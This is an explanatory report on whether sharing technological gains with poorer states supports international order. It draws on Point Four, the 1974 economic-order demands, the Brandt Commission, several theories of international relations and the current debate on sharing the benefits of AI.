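# Whether sharing technology gains with poorer states supports international order

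## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The idea that powerful states can steady the international order by sharing the gains of new technology with poorer ones has been part of public diplomacy since at least 1949. In his inaugural address on 20 January that year, President Harry Truman set out four courses for American foreign policy. The first three were support for the United Nations, economic recovery programmes such as the Marshall Plan for Europe, and help for friendly states against aggression. The fourth, soon known as Point Four, offered American technical knowledge to what people then called underdeveloped areas. It took the country by surprise, according to the Truman Library's *Background Essay on Point Four Program*.

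Truman justified sharing technology on grounds of security as well as charity. The poverty of more than half the world, he said in the address, was a threat "both to them and to more prosperous areas". Five months later, in *The Point Four Program*, Truman (1949) told Congress that people whose hopes came to nothing might turn to "false doctrines" that promised progress through tyranny, and that development would strengthen the United Nations and "the fabric of world peace". The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Point Four* (1949), a background paper for Congress, went further, predicting that recipients would live better and trade more, that the United Nations would gain credit from running part of the programme, and that recipient peoples would feel good will towards the United States and be readier to support its policies. Together, these effects would create a "stronger structure of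 international order and justice".

Truman had economic aims as well as peace. He told Congress that the United States needed the products of these countries and that richer customers would buy more American goods. He also acknowledged that instability kept foreign investors away, while the lack of investment helped cause the instability. He proposed to break this circle by acting first, with technical help and public guarantees for private investors. The circle still makes the claim harder to test, because a calm country that receives technology may have received it because it was calm.

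### The same claim from the other side

Twenty-five years later the intended recipients made the case themselves, on very different terms. Most of the former colonies were independent by then, and in the spring of 1974 they used a special session of the UN General Assembly to press for a new economic order. The Assembly's *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974) opens with the complaint that the benefits of technological progress "are not shared equitably". Developing countries had 70 per cent of the world's people and 30 per cent of its income, under a system that dated from before most of them existed as states. They wanted access to modern science and technology, and help in creating technology of their own. They also asked for a code of conduct for technology transfer, better terms of access, more help with research, and commercial practices that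 suited buyers as well as sellers, in a programme of action adopted alongside the declaration.

In an essay reprinted in the Decolonial Centre's *The New International Economic Order*, the historian Nils Gilman reads the whole set of demands as an assertion of "economic sovereignty". He traces their more immediate roots to the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who led the UN's regional commission for Latin America and then its conference on trade and development.

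Truman and the states of 1974 both promised that sharing technology would bring peace, but Truman's offer had terms. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs paper describes help for countries that showed a readiness to cooperate with "peace-loving nations", with recipients paying a substantial part of the cost. This is an early case of conditional access, meaning access to a technology in return for accepting rules, inspection or political alignment. The states of 1974 said they were owed technology and wanted assistance "free of any political or military conditions". They also wanted it to help change the economic system, whereas Truman had hoped it would win friends for the system the United States was building. People who agree that sharing technology supports international order can therefore mean nearly opposite things.

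### Terms

International order means the rules, institutions and shared expectations by which states conduct their relations. The term does not imply approval. An order can be unjust, as the states behind the 1974 declaration thought theirs was. An order is stable if it lasts without major war, mass rule-breaking or the defection of states to a rival order. A stable order can still change. If the rich states had agreed to everything in the 1974 programme, the rules of trade would have changed a good deal, and the order might have been more stable as a result.

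Supporting international order also differs from supporting any one state's foreign policy, but the officials of 1949 treated support for American policies and support for international order as much the same thing. A month after Truman's speech, the Under Secretary was asking how to tie the new programme "definitely to our foreign policy objectives", according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting (UM–6)* (1949). A recipient that becomes a loyal ally of the giver may strengthen the order, or only one camp within it.

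Poorer states and weaker states overlap but are not the same. A poorer state has a low income per head. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) follows the World Bank in drawing the line at a national income of $14,005 a head in 2023. A weaker state has little ability to influence what other states do, or to resist them. China was below the World Bank's line in 2023 but is one of the two strongest states in the world. India is far below the line and has nuclear weapons, while Luxembourg is far above it and cannot threaten any other state. Arguments about development and resentment concern poorer states, while arguments about rivalry and the balance of power concern weaker states that might stop being weak with help.

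Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to give other states access to a technology's gains beyond what the market would give them. A subsidy that lets a poor country buy tractors qualifies, but an ordinary commercial sale does not. Power sharing is a transfer large enough to change the relative power of giver and recipient. Point Four was benefit sharing, since its planners expected to spend mostly on the salaries and expenses of a few thousand technicians, experts and students. Handing over the means to build a modern arms industry would be power sharing. The line between the two is blurred, because even money changes relative power if there is enough of it and the giver cannot take it back. The distinction still matters because a government that gives up something it values highly, such as a weapons programme, may want power in exchange and not just benefits, and power is what a leading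 state is least willing to give up.

What a state shares also matters. It may share *inputs*, meaning the machines, designs, trained people or, for AI, compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems) that a country needs to make or run the technology itself. It may give *access to finished systems*, which the recipient can use but not build, and often cannot keep if the owner withdraws them. It may give *money*, which the recipient can spend as it chooses but which brings no knowledge of the technology. Or it may share *safety capacity*, which for AI means the skills, tools, institutions and access a state needs to test systems, defend against their misuse and respond to incidents.

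Point Four's public health plans included something close to what is now called safety capacity. The planners of 1949 noted that rich countries, which relied on quarantine against epidemics, had a particularly large stake in poor countries' health services because infectious diseases cross borders. Aid of this kind makes the giver safer whether or not the recipient feels grateful.

### The claim as a chain

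The claim is causal, and it requires four conditions to hold. A powerful state shares the gains of a technology, and the benefit reaches the recipient (*delivery*). The recipient's conduct then changes (*response*), and that conduct matters to the order (*relevance*). Finally, any new dangers from the transfer do not outweigh the gain (*side effects*). If each condition had a seven-in-ten chance of holding, independently of the others, a given transfer would do what its advocates hope about one time in four. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows how success can be unlikely overall even when each step is plausible.

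Point Four is a fair example of trouble at the delivery stage. In February 1949 officials expected a budget of $70 million to $100 million, but Truman asked Congress for $45 million. According to the State Department's *Legislative Background of Point Four Program*, the House cut the sum to $25 million, the Senate passed its own bill by a single vote, and the two chambers settled on $35 million in June 1950. A Senate committee then tried to reduce the appropriation to $10 million before changing its mind. The final appropriation of $34.5 million came in September 1950, almost twenty months after the speech.

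*Point Four*, published in The Spectator in June 1950, said that few people had expected Truman's offer to have so little to show. UN members were then discussing how to raise $20 million for development, in a year when the United States had authorised more than $3.1 billion for foreign aid of all kinds. *The United States Point Four Program* points out that UN agencies already had technical assistance programmes before Truman spoke. Money did eventually arrive, but nobody could expect such small sums, arriving so late, to have changed the conduct of many governments by 1950.

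In the 1950s the Soviet Union supported 156 large industrial projects in China, supplying its best machinery and training Chinese engineers, supervisors and technicians. If sharing technology secured loyalty, this transfer should have secured a great deal of it, but China left the Soviet-led order. The alliance broke down around 1960, China became a rival for the leadership of the communist world, and in 1969 soldiers of the two countries fought on their common border. One case cannot show that the transfer had no effect on Chinese policy, and the alliance might have ended sooner without it.

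**Relevance.** Even if delivery and response both go well, the recipient may be in no position to affect the international order. Point Four covered 72 non-self-governing territories with more than 200 million inhabitants. A colony had no army or treaties of its own and, with rare exceptions, no vote at the United Nations. However much the programme helped people there, their good will could not shape a state's conduct until independence. The planners knew these territories mattered in the contest with communism, so their inclusion can be read as a bet on future states, but it changed little in the order of 1950.

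Sharing technology can have side effects, which givers sometimes foresee. The planners of Point Four warned that better health would at first make populations grow faster than poor economies could easily support, but they expected rising output to make up for it. Side effects are more serious when they threaten international order directly. Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, may have brought some recipients closer to a bomb. Soviet aid to China is partly another example, since it helped industrialise a state that became an adversary.

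### Good for growth, good for justice, good for order

Judged as development policy, the Chinese projects worked. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, follow Chinese steel plants for more than four decades. They compare plants that received both Soviet machines and Soviet training with plants that received only the machines, a difference that arose because some projects ran late and the alliance ended without warning. In the paper's 2022 version, the plants with both did much better, and the advantage lasted, while machines alone gave a short-lived boost. The benefits also spread to other firms. Researchers can measure these effects so cleanly partly because the political relationship collapsed.

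A transfer of technology can help a poor country's economy grow without making the international order more stable. Whether sharing is just is also a separate question from whether it supports order. If poor countries have a right to a fairer share of technology, as some states argued in 1974, then evidence that sharing fails to prevent wars is no reason to withhold it. A payment that keeps a belligerent government peaceful may support order without being just or helping that country's economy. This report examines only the claim about order, which needs its own evidence.

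### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of outcome are relevant to the claim. The most direct is whether war occurs, but major wars are so rare that researchers could hardly ever show that a single programme affected them.

Compliance with rules is a more useful measure of order. Researchers can check whether states that received nuclear, medical or environmental technology complied with the treaty that came with it, and whether similar states without the technology complied less. The comparison is essential because governments often sign rules they meant to follow anyway.

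Votes and alignment, such as how often a recipient sides with the giver at the United Nations, are plentiful and easy to count, but they are weak evidence. A government may give up very little by casting a vote, and agreement with the giver measures influence, which may or may not help the order as a whole. A text in the General Assembly can also be far from a change in conduct. A delegate from one of the new states told the Assembly of their regret at the many reservations around the 1974 declaration, and asked for real political will to carry it out.

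Membership of rival institutions is the last of the four. A state that leaves an alliance or trade system for a competing one has clearly defected. But many states join both, and joining the second is evidence against the order only if they stop following the rules of the first.

Whichever outcome one counts, the way givers choose recipients can distort the evidence. Point Four was for countries ready to cooperate, and the 1950 law required the President to end any programme that was not consistent with American foreign policy. Under rules like these, recipients will look more cooperative than other states even if the technology has no influence on them. A list of friendly recipients therefore doesn't help to show whether the technology had an effect. Comparing recipients before and after they received it helps, as does an accident of timing such as the one behind the steel-plant study.

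### The AI version

In artificial intelligence the claim starts from the worry that the gains will stay where the technology is made. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that the present course may exclude billions of people, above all in poorer countries. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both include wide benefit in their stated missions, and a UN advisory body has called for sharing in the name of development and self-determination. The argument becomes one about international order when, as Dennis and colleagues describe, a frontier AI state (one that hosts developers of the most capable general systems, chiefly the United States and China) offers access in return for keeping safety rules, or in the hope that reducing the fear of being left behind will make a dangerous race less likely. Some American officials simply want to spread American AI before rivals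 can spread theirs. *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, published in Tech Policy Press, objects that sharing on those lines may reinforce American dominance and leave poorer countries with little more autonomy or leverage than before. This resembles the quarrel of 1949 and 1974, except that the owner of an AI system that runs in its own data centres can switch off a recipient's access at any time, which the supplier of a steelworks could not do.

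## Does a better share make weaker states accept the order?

A government that receives technology has no obvious reason to behave differently afterwards, so the claim that sharing supports order needs an explanation of why the recipient would accept rules that other states wrote. The American political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers one of the fullest explanations, although he was writing about the aftermath of great wars, not about poverty.

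### Restraint in exchange for consent

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) begins with a state that has just won a major war. It can dominate the other states, withdraw from their disputes, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept. The third option is attractive because rules that suit the winner may still serve it after its lead shrinks. Weaker states can see this too, and they have reasons to hold back. The winner may exploit or abandon them, and if they expect it to decline, they may get better terms by waiting.

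The winner can overcome weaker states' doubts by joining institutions that limit how it can use its power, forgoing gains it could have taken immediately, and letting those states see its decisions and argue with them. In return, they commit themselves to the order. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept defeat because the winning party cannot use one victory to stay in office for ever, and he thinks institutions can limit the "returns to power" among states in a similar way.

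Ikenberry tests the idea on the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. After Napoleon's defeat, the powers discussed a general security guarantee, but it failed, mainly because the governments could not make credible commitments. Russia's policy, for instance, depended on the whims of one tsar. In 1919 a bargain was possible, and Ikenberry largely blames its failure on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power. Conditions were much better in 1945. The United States was far more powerful than its allies, which made them eager for commitments, and the main partners were democracies, whose promises other governments could more easily check and believe.

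That success is hard to interpret because fear of the Soviet Union also held the allies together during the Cold War. Ikenberry therefore gives particular weight to the 1990s. The Soviet Union had collapsed and the American lead had grown, yet the allies neither armed against the United States nor left its institutions.

Ikenberry acknowledges another possible reading of the 1990s, in which the United States was so far ahead that resistance looked futile, and its allies behaved well out of resignation as much as consent. The two readings predict much the same conduct while there is only one strong power, but different conduct once weaker states can turn to a second. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, calls the book a "hugely successful first step" but is sceptical of its central idea, that institutions bind the states that create them. The American invasion of Iraq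 in 2003, without the authority of the UN Security Council, gave critics a good example of institutions failing to do so. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, revisited his argument in light of that war and China's rise.

In Ikenberry's theory, the leader wins consent by restraining itself, and a generous gift of technology that it can cancel at any time involves very little restraint. Such a gift may even add to the fear of domination, because the recipient comes to depend on something it cannot secure. On this logic, a smaller benefit under rules that the giver cannot change alone should do more to support order. Ikenberry's best evidence comes from relations among rich industrial democracies. He thinks binding commitments work less well between other kinds of state, and many poorer states are not democracies, so his findings don't automatically apply to them.

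### Which states can upset an order?

Consent also matters in power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958 and later developed with Jacek Kugler. The theory describes a pyramid of states, with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it and many weak states at the bottom. A state is *satisfied* if it thinks the existing rules serve it well enough. War over the order becomes likely when a dissatisfied state grows strong enough to match the dominant one. A satisfied state can overtake the dominant one without war, as the United States overtook Britain around 1900.

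In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler examined the leading powers from 1860 to 1975. They found no wars between the main contenders while one side was clearly stronger, or while the two were level and neither was overtaking the other. When one was overtaking the other, war followed in about half the cases. This supports the theory's claim about power, but the case for sharing depends on satisfaction, which the study did not measure. Without a measure that is independent of whether states fought, the argument becomes circular, and the United States of 1900 counts as satisfied because it did not fight. Later researchers tried to measure satisfaction through indirect signs, such as how closely a state's alliances resembled those of the dominant power.

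Organski assumed that many weak states were dissatisfied but too weak to pose much danger to the world order. If he was right, sharing technology with Bolivia or Chad may help those countries a great deal without making peace among the great powers more likely. Sharing with a large, rising state could help keep the peace if it made that state more willing to accept the rules before its power matched the leader's. But the same transfer might also help that state catch up sooner.

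Weak states can still matter in their own regions. Douglas Lemke later applied the theory to regional groups of minor powers and found a broadly similar pattern of wars, although the pattern fitted Africa less well. Some rules also work only if nearly every state follows them. A country with almost no army can undermine epidemic reporting by concealing an outbreak. Discontent among weak states therefore matters for some parts of international order and hardly at all for others.

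The dominant power may also be dissatisfied. Rauch argues that if rising powers can be satisfied or dissatisfied, so can the dominant power, and that a complete theory would have to include its attitude. A sharing programme might please every recipient but persuade voters in the leading state that the order was a bad bargain for them. The country most able to damage the order would then be less willing to maintain it.

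### Can justice strengthen order?

The danger of war cannot justify sharing with states that threaten nobody, so many supporters of sharing with them have appealed to justice instead. According to *Hoarding or Sharing*, a 1975 review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, the political scientist Richard Sterling compared the world to an industrialising country. He argued that a sense of justice had helped keep the peace where national elites shared wealth, education and status, while elites who hoarded them often lost everything to revolution. Sterling thought the rich countries were in the position of a small elite facing a large, poor population.

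The comparison with poor people inside a country is limited, because poor states would find it harder to revolt together. A country's poor live near its elite, outnumber its soldiers and can sometimes seize its capital. Poor states are scattered across the world and often quarrel with one another, and the international order has no single seat of power they could capture. Their rulers may also benefit from that order. Widespread resentment among their populations therefore may not lead their governments to challenge it together.

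The Australian scholar Hedley Bull treated the connection between justice and order more cautiously. In a 1971 essay he defined international order as the pattern of conduct that allows states to coexist by limiting violence, keeping agreements and respecting one another's jurisdiction. In his account, conservatives and revolutionaries both think that justice and order conflict, but conservatives put order first and revolutionaries put justice first. Liberals are reluctant to accept that they must choose, and tend to believe that righting injustices, including economic ones, is the way to strengthen order. Truman's case for Point Four was liberal in this sense.

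Bull thought states could make a just change without harming the order if those concerned agreed that it was just, as Britain and India did over Indian independence. Even if some object, broad agreement that includes the great powers may be enough. His example was Britain's suppression of the slave trade, which had the authority of the Congress of Vienna. Without such agreement, a state that presses its claim reopens questions that others had treated as closed for the sake of coexistence. India did this in 1961 when it took Portugal's remaining territory in India by force.

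On this account, transferring technology supports order most reliably when giver and recipient already agree on what is fair. They did not agree in 1974, as the reservations to the UN declaration on a new economic order showed. A limited agreement on vaccines or seeds may therefore be safer for order than a general settlement of what states owe each other, even if it leaves most of the injustice in place.

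By the early 1980s Bull had become more sympathetic to the newer states, which by then made up most of the international order's members. He argued that an order that ignored their demands for justice would lose their support. The mechanism is legitimacy, meaning the readiness to follow a rule because one thinks it right. Governments can also obey out of fear or for profit, but those threats and rewards must be constantly maintained, while a rule that most governments think fair needs less enforcement. The views of even weak states therefore matter to some extent, although it is hard to tell from outside whether a government obeys out of conviction or because it has no alternative.

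Bull also noticed that the moral purpose of aid is to help poor people, but donors give it to governments, which decide how to distribute it and may not distribute it at all. This complicates the argument about legitimacy, because equipment that never leaves the capital will not win over a public that resents the order, and a successful programme of village clinics may not change the policy of a government that resents it.

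### The appeal to mutual interest

In 1977 Willy Brandt, a former chancellor of West Germany, formed an independent commission that tried to get beyond this quarrel over fairness. Its 18 members were politicians and economists from rich countries ("the North") and poor ones ("the South"). Its 1980 report, *North-South: A Programme for Survival*, sold nearly a million copies, according to Globalautonomy.ca. The commission argued that North and South had shared interests and could strike a bargain. In trade, for instance, poor countries wanted better terms for their exports, while rich ones wanted steady prices, secure supplies of raw materials and cheaper manufactured goods.

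The bargain would have been large. The Overseas Development Institute's briefing paper *The Brandt Commission* (March 1980) reports that rich countries were to raise official aid to 0.7 per cent of national product by 1985, which meant about $30 billion more a year, and to 1 per cent by 2000. With other measures, the extra public money would come to $50–60 billion a year by 1985. Some of it would be raised automatically, perhaps through a sliding-scale international tax or levies on trade, arms or seabed minerals. Poor countries would have more say in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and codes of conduct would cover the transfer of technology.

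Brandt said that survival depended on more than military balance and required "sustainable prosperity based on equitably shared resources", according to Brandt 21 Forum, a site that promotes his ideas. Henderson (1981), in *Survival, Development and the Report of the Brandt Commission*, thought this vision a serious and even absurd misreading of international events. He argued that the report was wrong about the sources of danger to humanity and too pessimistic about developing countries' prospects in the existing world economy. If he was right, poor countries could grow without the bargain, and rich countries did not need it for their safety.

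Even if the common interest was real, it was mostly long-term. The Overseas Development Institute pointed out that governments have short horizons and that industries facing foreign competition press them for protection, especially in a recession. Interests also differed within both the North and the South, and the Commission wanted them to agree on many linked questions at once. Rich countries had another reason to hesitate, because each would benefit from a calmer world whether or not it had helped pay for it.

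Leaders of 22 countries met at Cancún, Mexico, in October 1981 but reached no such bargain. A debt crisis began the next year, and incomes fell in much of Latin America and Africa. The rich countries as a group never reached the aid target. Even so, most poor states became more involved in the order during these years. They borrowed from the IMF on its terms, and dozens more joined the world trade system by the mid-1990s. If a failure to share threatened the order, as the Commission feared, they should have started to turn against it instead. Many had little choice, so their conduct is poor evidence that they were content. But it does suggest that the order could survive a great deal of discontent among weak states, even while their people suffered badly.

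### Wealth or control over the rules?

Stephen Krasner, by contrast, thought poor states wanted both power and wealth from the order, and expected control over its rules to bring both. *Structural Conflict* (1985), his study of their campaigns of the 1970s, is easily misread as arguing that they preferred power to wealth.

A country that relies on one or two exports suffers badly when prices fall, he argues, and a weak government cannot easily tax, borrow or retrain workers to limit the damage. Such a government will prefer rules under which states or international bodies, rather than markets, decide who gets what, especially if each state has a vote. Commodity agreements and an international authority over seabed minerals are examples. Growth alone will not end these demands, because a country can become richer and remain vulnerable.

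In 1974, a larger share of the world's gains had not made oil exporters more content with the rules, and it had given them more means to demand a change. Algeria, whose oil income had just jumped, requested the special session of the UN General Assembly that produced the Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order. Other oil exporters supported the campaign for that order when they had more money than ever before.

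Later events fit Krasner's argument less neatly. Many governments dropped or softened their demands in the 1980s. Krasner could reply that they had lost their bargaining power because of the fall in oil prices and the debt crisis. But several East Asian countries also grew rich by exporting under the existing trade rules, and they became some of the order's more dependable members. Growing richer seems to have made at least some states more willing to accept rules they had not written, particularly where the wealth came with factories and skills that made them less vulnerable.

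So the form of sharing matters. Cheap access to a finished product leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier. Being able to make the product, or having a vote on the terms of supply, reduces the dependence that Krasner thought drove the conflict, and also transfers some power to the recipient.

Robert W. Tucker thought that handing over such power would be a mistake. In *The Inequality of Nations* (1977), he disputed the belief that a more equal system would also be more orderly. He noted that governments demanding equality with the powerful wanted it for their states, and he saw no guarantee that they would extend it to their own citizens or to weaker neighbours. Moving power from Washington to several regional capitals would not eliminate it, and its new holders might care less about general peace. *The Global Logic of the Neoconservatives* (1978), a critical review article, attributes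 to him the underlying view that inequality is inherent in the system of states and that the new sensibility questioning it has no basis in history.

Tucker's warning is strongest against power sharing. A state that gains a modern arms industry may well use it against a neighbour, but better seeds or a vaccine factory hardly change the balance of power. His appeal to history is less convincing. States have always been unequal, but that doesn't mean every degree of inequality is equally stable, or that governments which accepted inequality in one century will accept it in the next.

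### Can growth unsettle the recipient?

These arguments mostly treat the recipient as a single actor with a settled government, which many new states of the 1950s and 1960s lacked. Max Millikan and Walt Rostow, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addressed this problem in *A Proposal* (1957), urging the United States to offer long-term capital and technical help to countries that could use it productively. They relied on steady growth rather than gratitude, arguing that growth would give ambitious people in new nations constructive work, strengthen governments that delivered results, and make extremist movements and foreign adventures less tempting.

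Samuel Huntington turned much of this around in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). He accepted that rich, modern countries were usually stable, and so were very traditional ones. The trouble came in between, when people left their villages, learned to read and heard how others lived. He called this process *social mobilisation* and summed up its effects in a chain of ratios:

- social frustration = social mobilisation ÷ economic development
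- political participation = social frustration ÷ opportunities for mobility
- political instability = political participation ÷ political institutionalisation

The first line means that people become frustrated when their wants grow faster than the economy's ability to meet them. The second means that frustrated people turn to politics if they cannot get ahead through work or by moving. Under the third, their demands produce instability if parties, courts and ministries are too weak to handle them. Substituting each line into the next gives instability as mobilisation divided by the product of development, mobility and institutionalisation.

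Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but a made-up example shows how the argument works. Suppose a new technology doubles social mobilisation and raises economic development by half. Frustration is then 2 ÷ 1.5, or about a third higher. If the technology instead triples development, frustration is 2 ÷ 3, or a third lower. Huntington's ratios therefore suggest watching for technologies that raise expectations quickly and incomes slowly in countries whose institutions are already struggling, rather than treating all technology transfer as dangerous. Mass communications could have this effect if jobs are slow to follow.

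Iran and South Korea support different answers. Iran had oil money, Western technology and very fast growth in the 1960s and early 1970s, but had a revolution in 1979. South Korea received heavy American aid, and its fast growth lasted much longer. It also had coups and large protests, but it stayed firmly within the American-led order. Institutions and how widely the gains were shared within each country probably explain part of the difference, but the countries differed in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

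The two cases also show that domestic upheaval does not always disturb international order. Iran's revolution did, since militants held American diplomats hostage with the new leadership's approval, and Iraq invaded in 1980. South Korea's coups had no comparable effect on the rules between states. Millikan and Rostow may be right that development eventually brings stability, and Huntington may be right that it brings upheaval first. The transition can take decades, so a powerful state that shares technology in the hope of a calmer world may face instability in the meantime.

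### Gifts and status

A recipient can become richer and more stable and still resent its place in the world. Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko have studied this in the foreign policies of China and Russia using social identity theory, a branch of psychology that examines how people respond when their group ranks below another. They describe several strategies. A state may imitate the leading states in the hope of being accepted as one of them (*social mobility*). It may try to surpass them in the areas where they lead (*social competition*). Or it may seek distinction in another field, such as diplomacy or new ideas (*social creativity*).

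A state's choice of strategy depends partly on whether it expects the established powers to admit it to their group. A newcomer that is admitted after meeting their standards has reason to go on meeting them, but one that is kept out even though it has met them has more reason to compete. Status depends on recognition by others, so no state can simply buy it or build it at home. A seat at a summit, a senior post in an international body or a joint venture between equals may do more than a larger transfer of money.

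Gifts of technology can even make weaker states less willing to accept the order, because they make the difference in rank visible. Soviet engineers helped China greatly by teaching its workers to run a steel plant, but this also made China the pupil. By the late 1950s, Mao was impatient with that role and suspected Moscow of wanting control over Chinese defence. His quarrel with the Soviet leaders had other causes too, including ideology and policy towards the United States, but it is hard to explain if one considers only the machinery China received.

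This research is most useful for understanding large states that could plausibly claim a high rank. A small, poor state may also care about respect, but it is unlikely to try to rival the leading power, and its government may reasonably prefer a power station to a seat at a summit. Weaker states want different things, though advocates of sharing sometimes speak as if they all wanted the same. Malawi may care mainly about material help, while India or Brazil may care more about having a say in how others run the system.

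### What if there were enough for everyone?

In a paper on public policy for superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn point out that such systems could bring enormous economic growth. Most people value additional wealth less as they acquire more of it. If the gains were large enough, a small fraction of them could give everyone a very good life, and the winners would scarcely notice the cost. Wide sharing would then, they argue, be a cheap way to secure broad support. If so, much of this dispute would be easier to settle.

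Suppose world output grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. Two per cent of the new total is 20, as much as 20 per cent of the old one. Suppose also that a group of poorer countries produced 10 of the original 100. To make the case hard, assume that their own production stays at 10 while the rest of the world enjoys all the growth and gives them 2 per cent of the new total.

| | Before | After tenfold growth, with 2% shared | After tenfold growth, with shares unchanged |
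|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Poorer group's income | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Income of the rest | 90 | 970 | 900 |
| Poorer group's share | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Income of the rest per unit of the poorer group's | 9 | about 32 | 9 |

The poorer group's income triples, an enormous improvement for a country short of food, medicine and electricity. The rest of the world gives up 20 out of 990. If output grew a hundredfold, the same transfer would take only 0.2 per cent of the total. The argument therefore holds for states that care about how they live, and it gets stronger as the gains grow.

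For states that care about rank, the same figures are alarming. The group's share of world output falls from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, and the rest of the world's income rises from nine times the group's to about thirty-two times. To keep its old share, the group would need an income of 100, and it would still need 10 per cent of the total however large the total became. *Raising* its share would cost even more. If both sides spent 2 per cent of their income on their armed forces, the richer side's lead in military spending would also grow, from 1.6 to 18.8.

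The economist Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew nearly tenfold between 1950 and 2008, and that output per head more than tripled. Sharing became far more affordable for the rich countries, but their official aid mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of national income after 1970, well below the target the Brandt Commission had endorsed. Poorer states grew too, many of them quickly, and went on asking for more votes in the IMF and a permanent place on the Security Council. The growth that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn have in mind could be much larger and faster, so this history is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a low cost does not by itself make powerful states share and that higher incomes do not end claims about rank.

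States can seek distinction in different fields, so rank is not entirely zero-sum. Larson and Shevchenko's idea of social creativity depends on this, since a country that cannot be the richest may still lead in diplomacy, culture or some branch of science. A very capable AI system could leave other states fewer fields in which to lead if its owners came to dominate research, arms and industry at once. A government might then have all the material benefits it wanted but no field in which it could hope to come first.

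## Does spreading capability ease rivalry or intensify it?

The leading state also cares about rank, and its lead came from some of the technology it might share. The American political scientist Robert Gilpin built a theory of decline around this problem in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981).

### A lead that does not last

In Gilpin's account, a state becomes dominant because it does something better than its neighbours, such as organising armies or running factories. Its advantage shrinks as the neighbours learn from it. It still has to pay for its forces, and its allies have little reason to pay their share because they expect it to defend the order anyway. Meanwhile, rising states find it easier to force a change in the rules, and at some point they expect to gain more from the change than they would lose by forcing it. Gilpin thought great wars had usually settled such mismatches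 between the rules and the distribution of power.

Leading states often speed up the spread of capability. Gilpin writes that the dominant power "helps to create challenging powers" through trade, investment and colonial rule. Germanic tribes learned Roman methods of war, and Mongol horsemen acquired Chinese metalworking before they conquered China. Latecomers also have what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantages of backwardness. They can adopt tested methods without paying for the failed experiments, and they have less old machinery to protect.

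The same theory can support sharing, because Gilpin thought states could slow the spread of a technology but never stop it. If its lead will shrink anyway, the leading state may do better to trade some of it for promises about conduct while other states still want its technology. The choice depends largely on how long secrecy would last and on the technology involved, since a five-year delay may matter little for a farming method and a great deal for a weapon.

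Recipients also differ in their ability to use new technology. In the ancient world, a tribe could copy a weapon or a battle formation with little industry. A modern state needs scientists, engineers and factories to use advanced military technology, and most of the poorest countries have few of them, so a transfer is unlikely to turn these countries into challengers. Transfers to more capable states are more dangerous, but the conduct of those states also matters more to international order.

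Gilpin's examples are mostly powers that rose and fell, so they cannot show how often technology spread without producing a challenger. After 1945 the United States helped rebuild Western Europe and Japan, and within a few decades their industries were cutting into its trade surplus, but they remained American allies. The Soviet military challenge, which also raised the cost of American leadership, owed much less to American help. The post-war record suggests that spreading technology is more likely to shrink the leader's advantage than to create an enemy.

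### When the recipient gains more

A government that fears for its lead may refuse a transfer that would make it richer. Suppose that sharing a technology gains the giver 4 and the recipient 6. A giver that considers only its own gain will agree, while one that fears the recipient may object to gaining 2 less. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), students still learn the standard version of this dispute, in which liberals think states pursue absolute gains and realists think they pursue relative ones.

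Joseph Grieco, the realist who did most to start the modern debate, argued from 1988 that states care about both their own gains and how those gains compare with their partners'. A partner that gains more today may threaten them tomorrow, and no higher authority will protect them. He wrote a state's payoff as *U = V − k(W − V)*, where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap. If a state sharing technology gains 4 and the recipient gains 6, the sharing state's payoff is 4 − 2*k*, so it refuses to share once *k* exceeds 2. Grieco expected *k* to be higher between enemies than between allies, but thought it would rarely be zero.

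Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains can block cooperation between two states, but argued that they matter much less when there are more. An invented example shows why. Let the giver put a weight *r*, between 0 and 1, on relative gains and the remaining 1 − *r* on its own gain. Its payoff from sharing is then:

- with one other state: (1 − *r*) × 4 + *r* × (4 − 6) = 4 − 6*r*
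- with ten other states: (1 − *r*) × 4 + *r* × (4 − 0.6) = 4 − 0.6*r*

With one other state, the giver refuses to share if *r* is above two-thirds, a threshold equivalent to *k* = 2 in Grieco's formula. With ten other states, the giver compares its gain with their average gain. One of them has gained 6 and nine have gained nothing, so the average is 0.6. Even a government that cared only about relative gains would have a payoff of 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, so it would always share.

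Competition between suppliers can strengthen the case for sharing. Suppose two leading states, A and B, can each supply a third state, C, and B will do so if A refuses. The supplier again gains 4 and C gains 6. If A compares itself with the average of B and C, its payoff is 4 − 3*r* when it supplies C and −5*r* when B does. Supplying is better by 4 + 2*r*, so the advantage grows as A cares more about relative gains. The American officials who want to spread American AI before rivals can spread theirs reason in much the same way.

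The comparison with an average is misleading when one state worries the giver more than all the rest. Grieco made a related complaint in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. If the recipient in the ten-state example is a rival that accounts for nine-tenths of the comparison, the payoff becomes 4 − 5.4*r*, and the giver refuses if *r* is above about 0.74. For the United States, sharing with China is close to the case with one other state, while sharing with Kenya is closer to the case with ten. Snidal himself acknowledged that relative gains could affect who cooperates with whom when a few states matter far more than the others.

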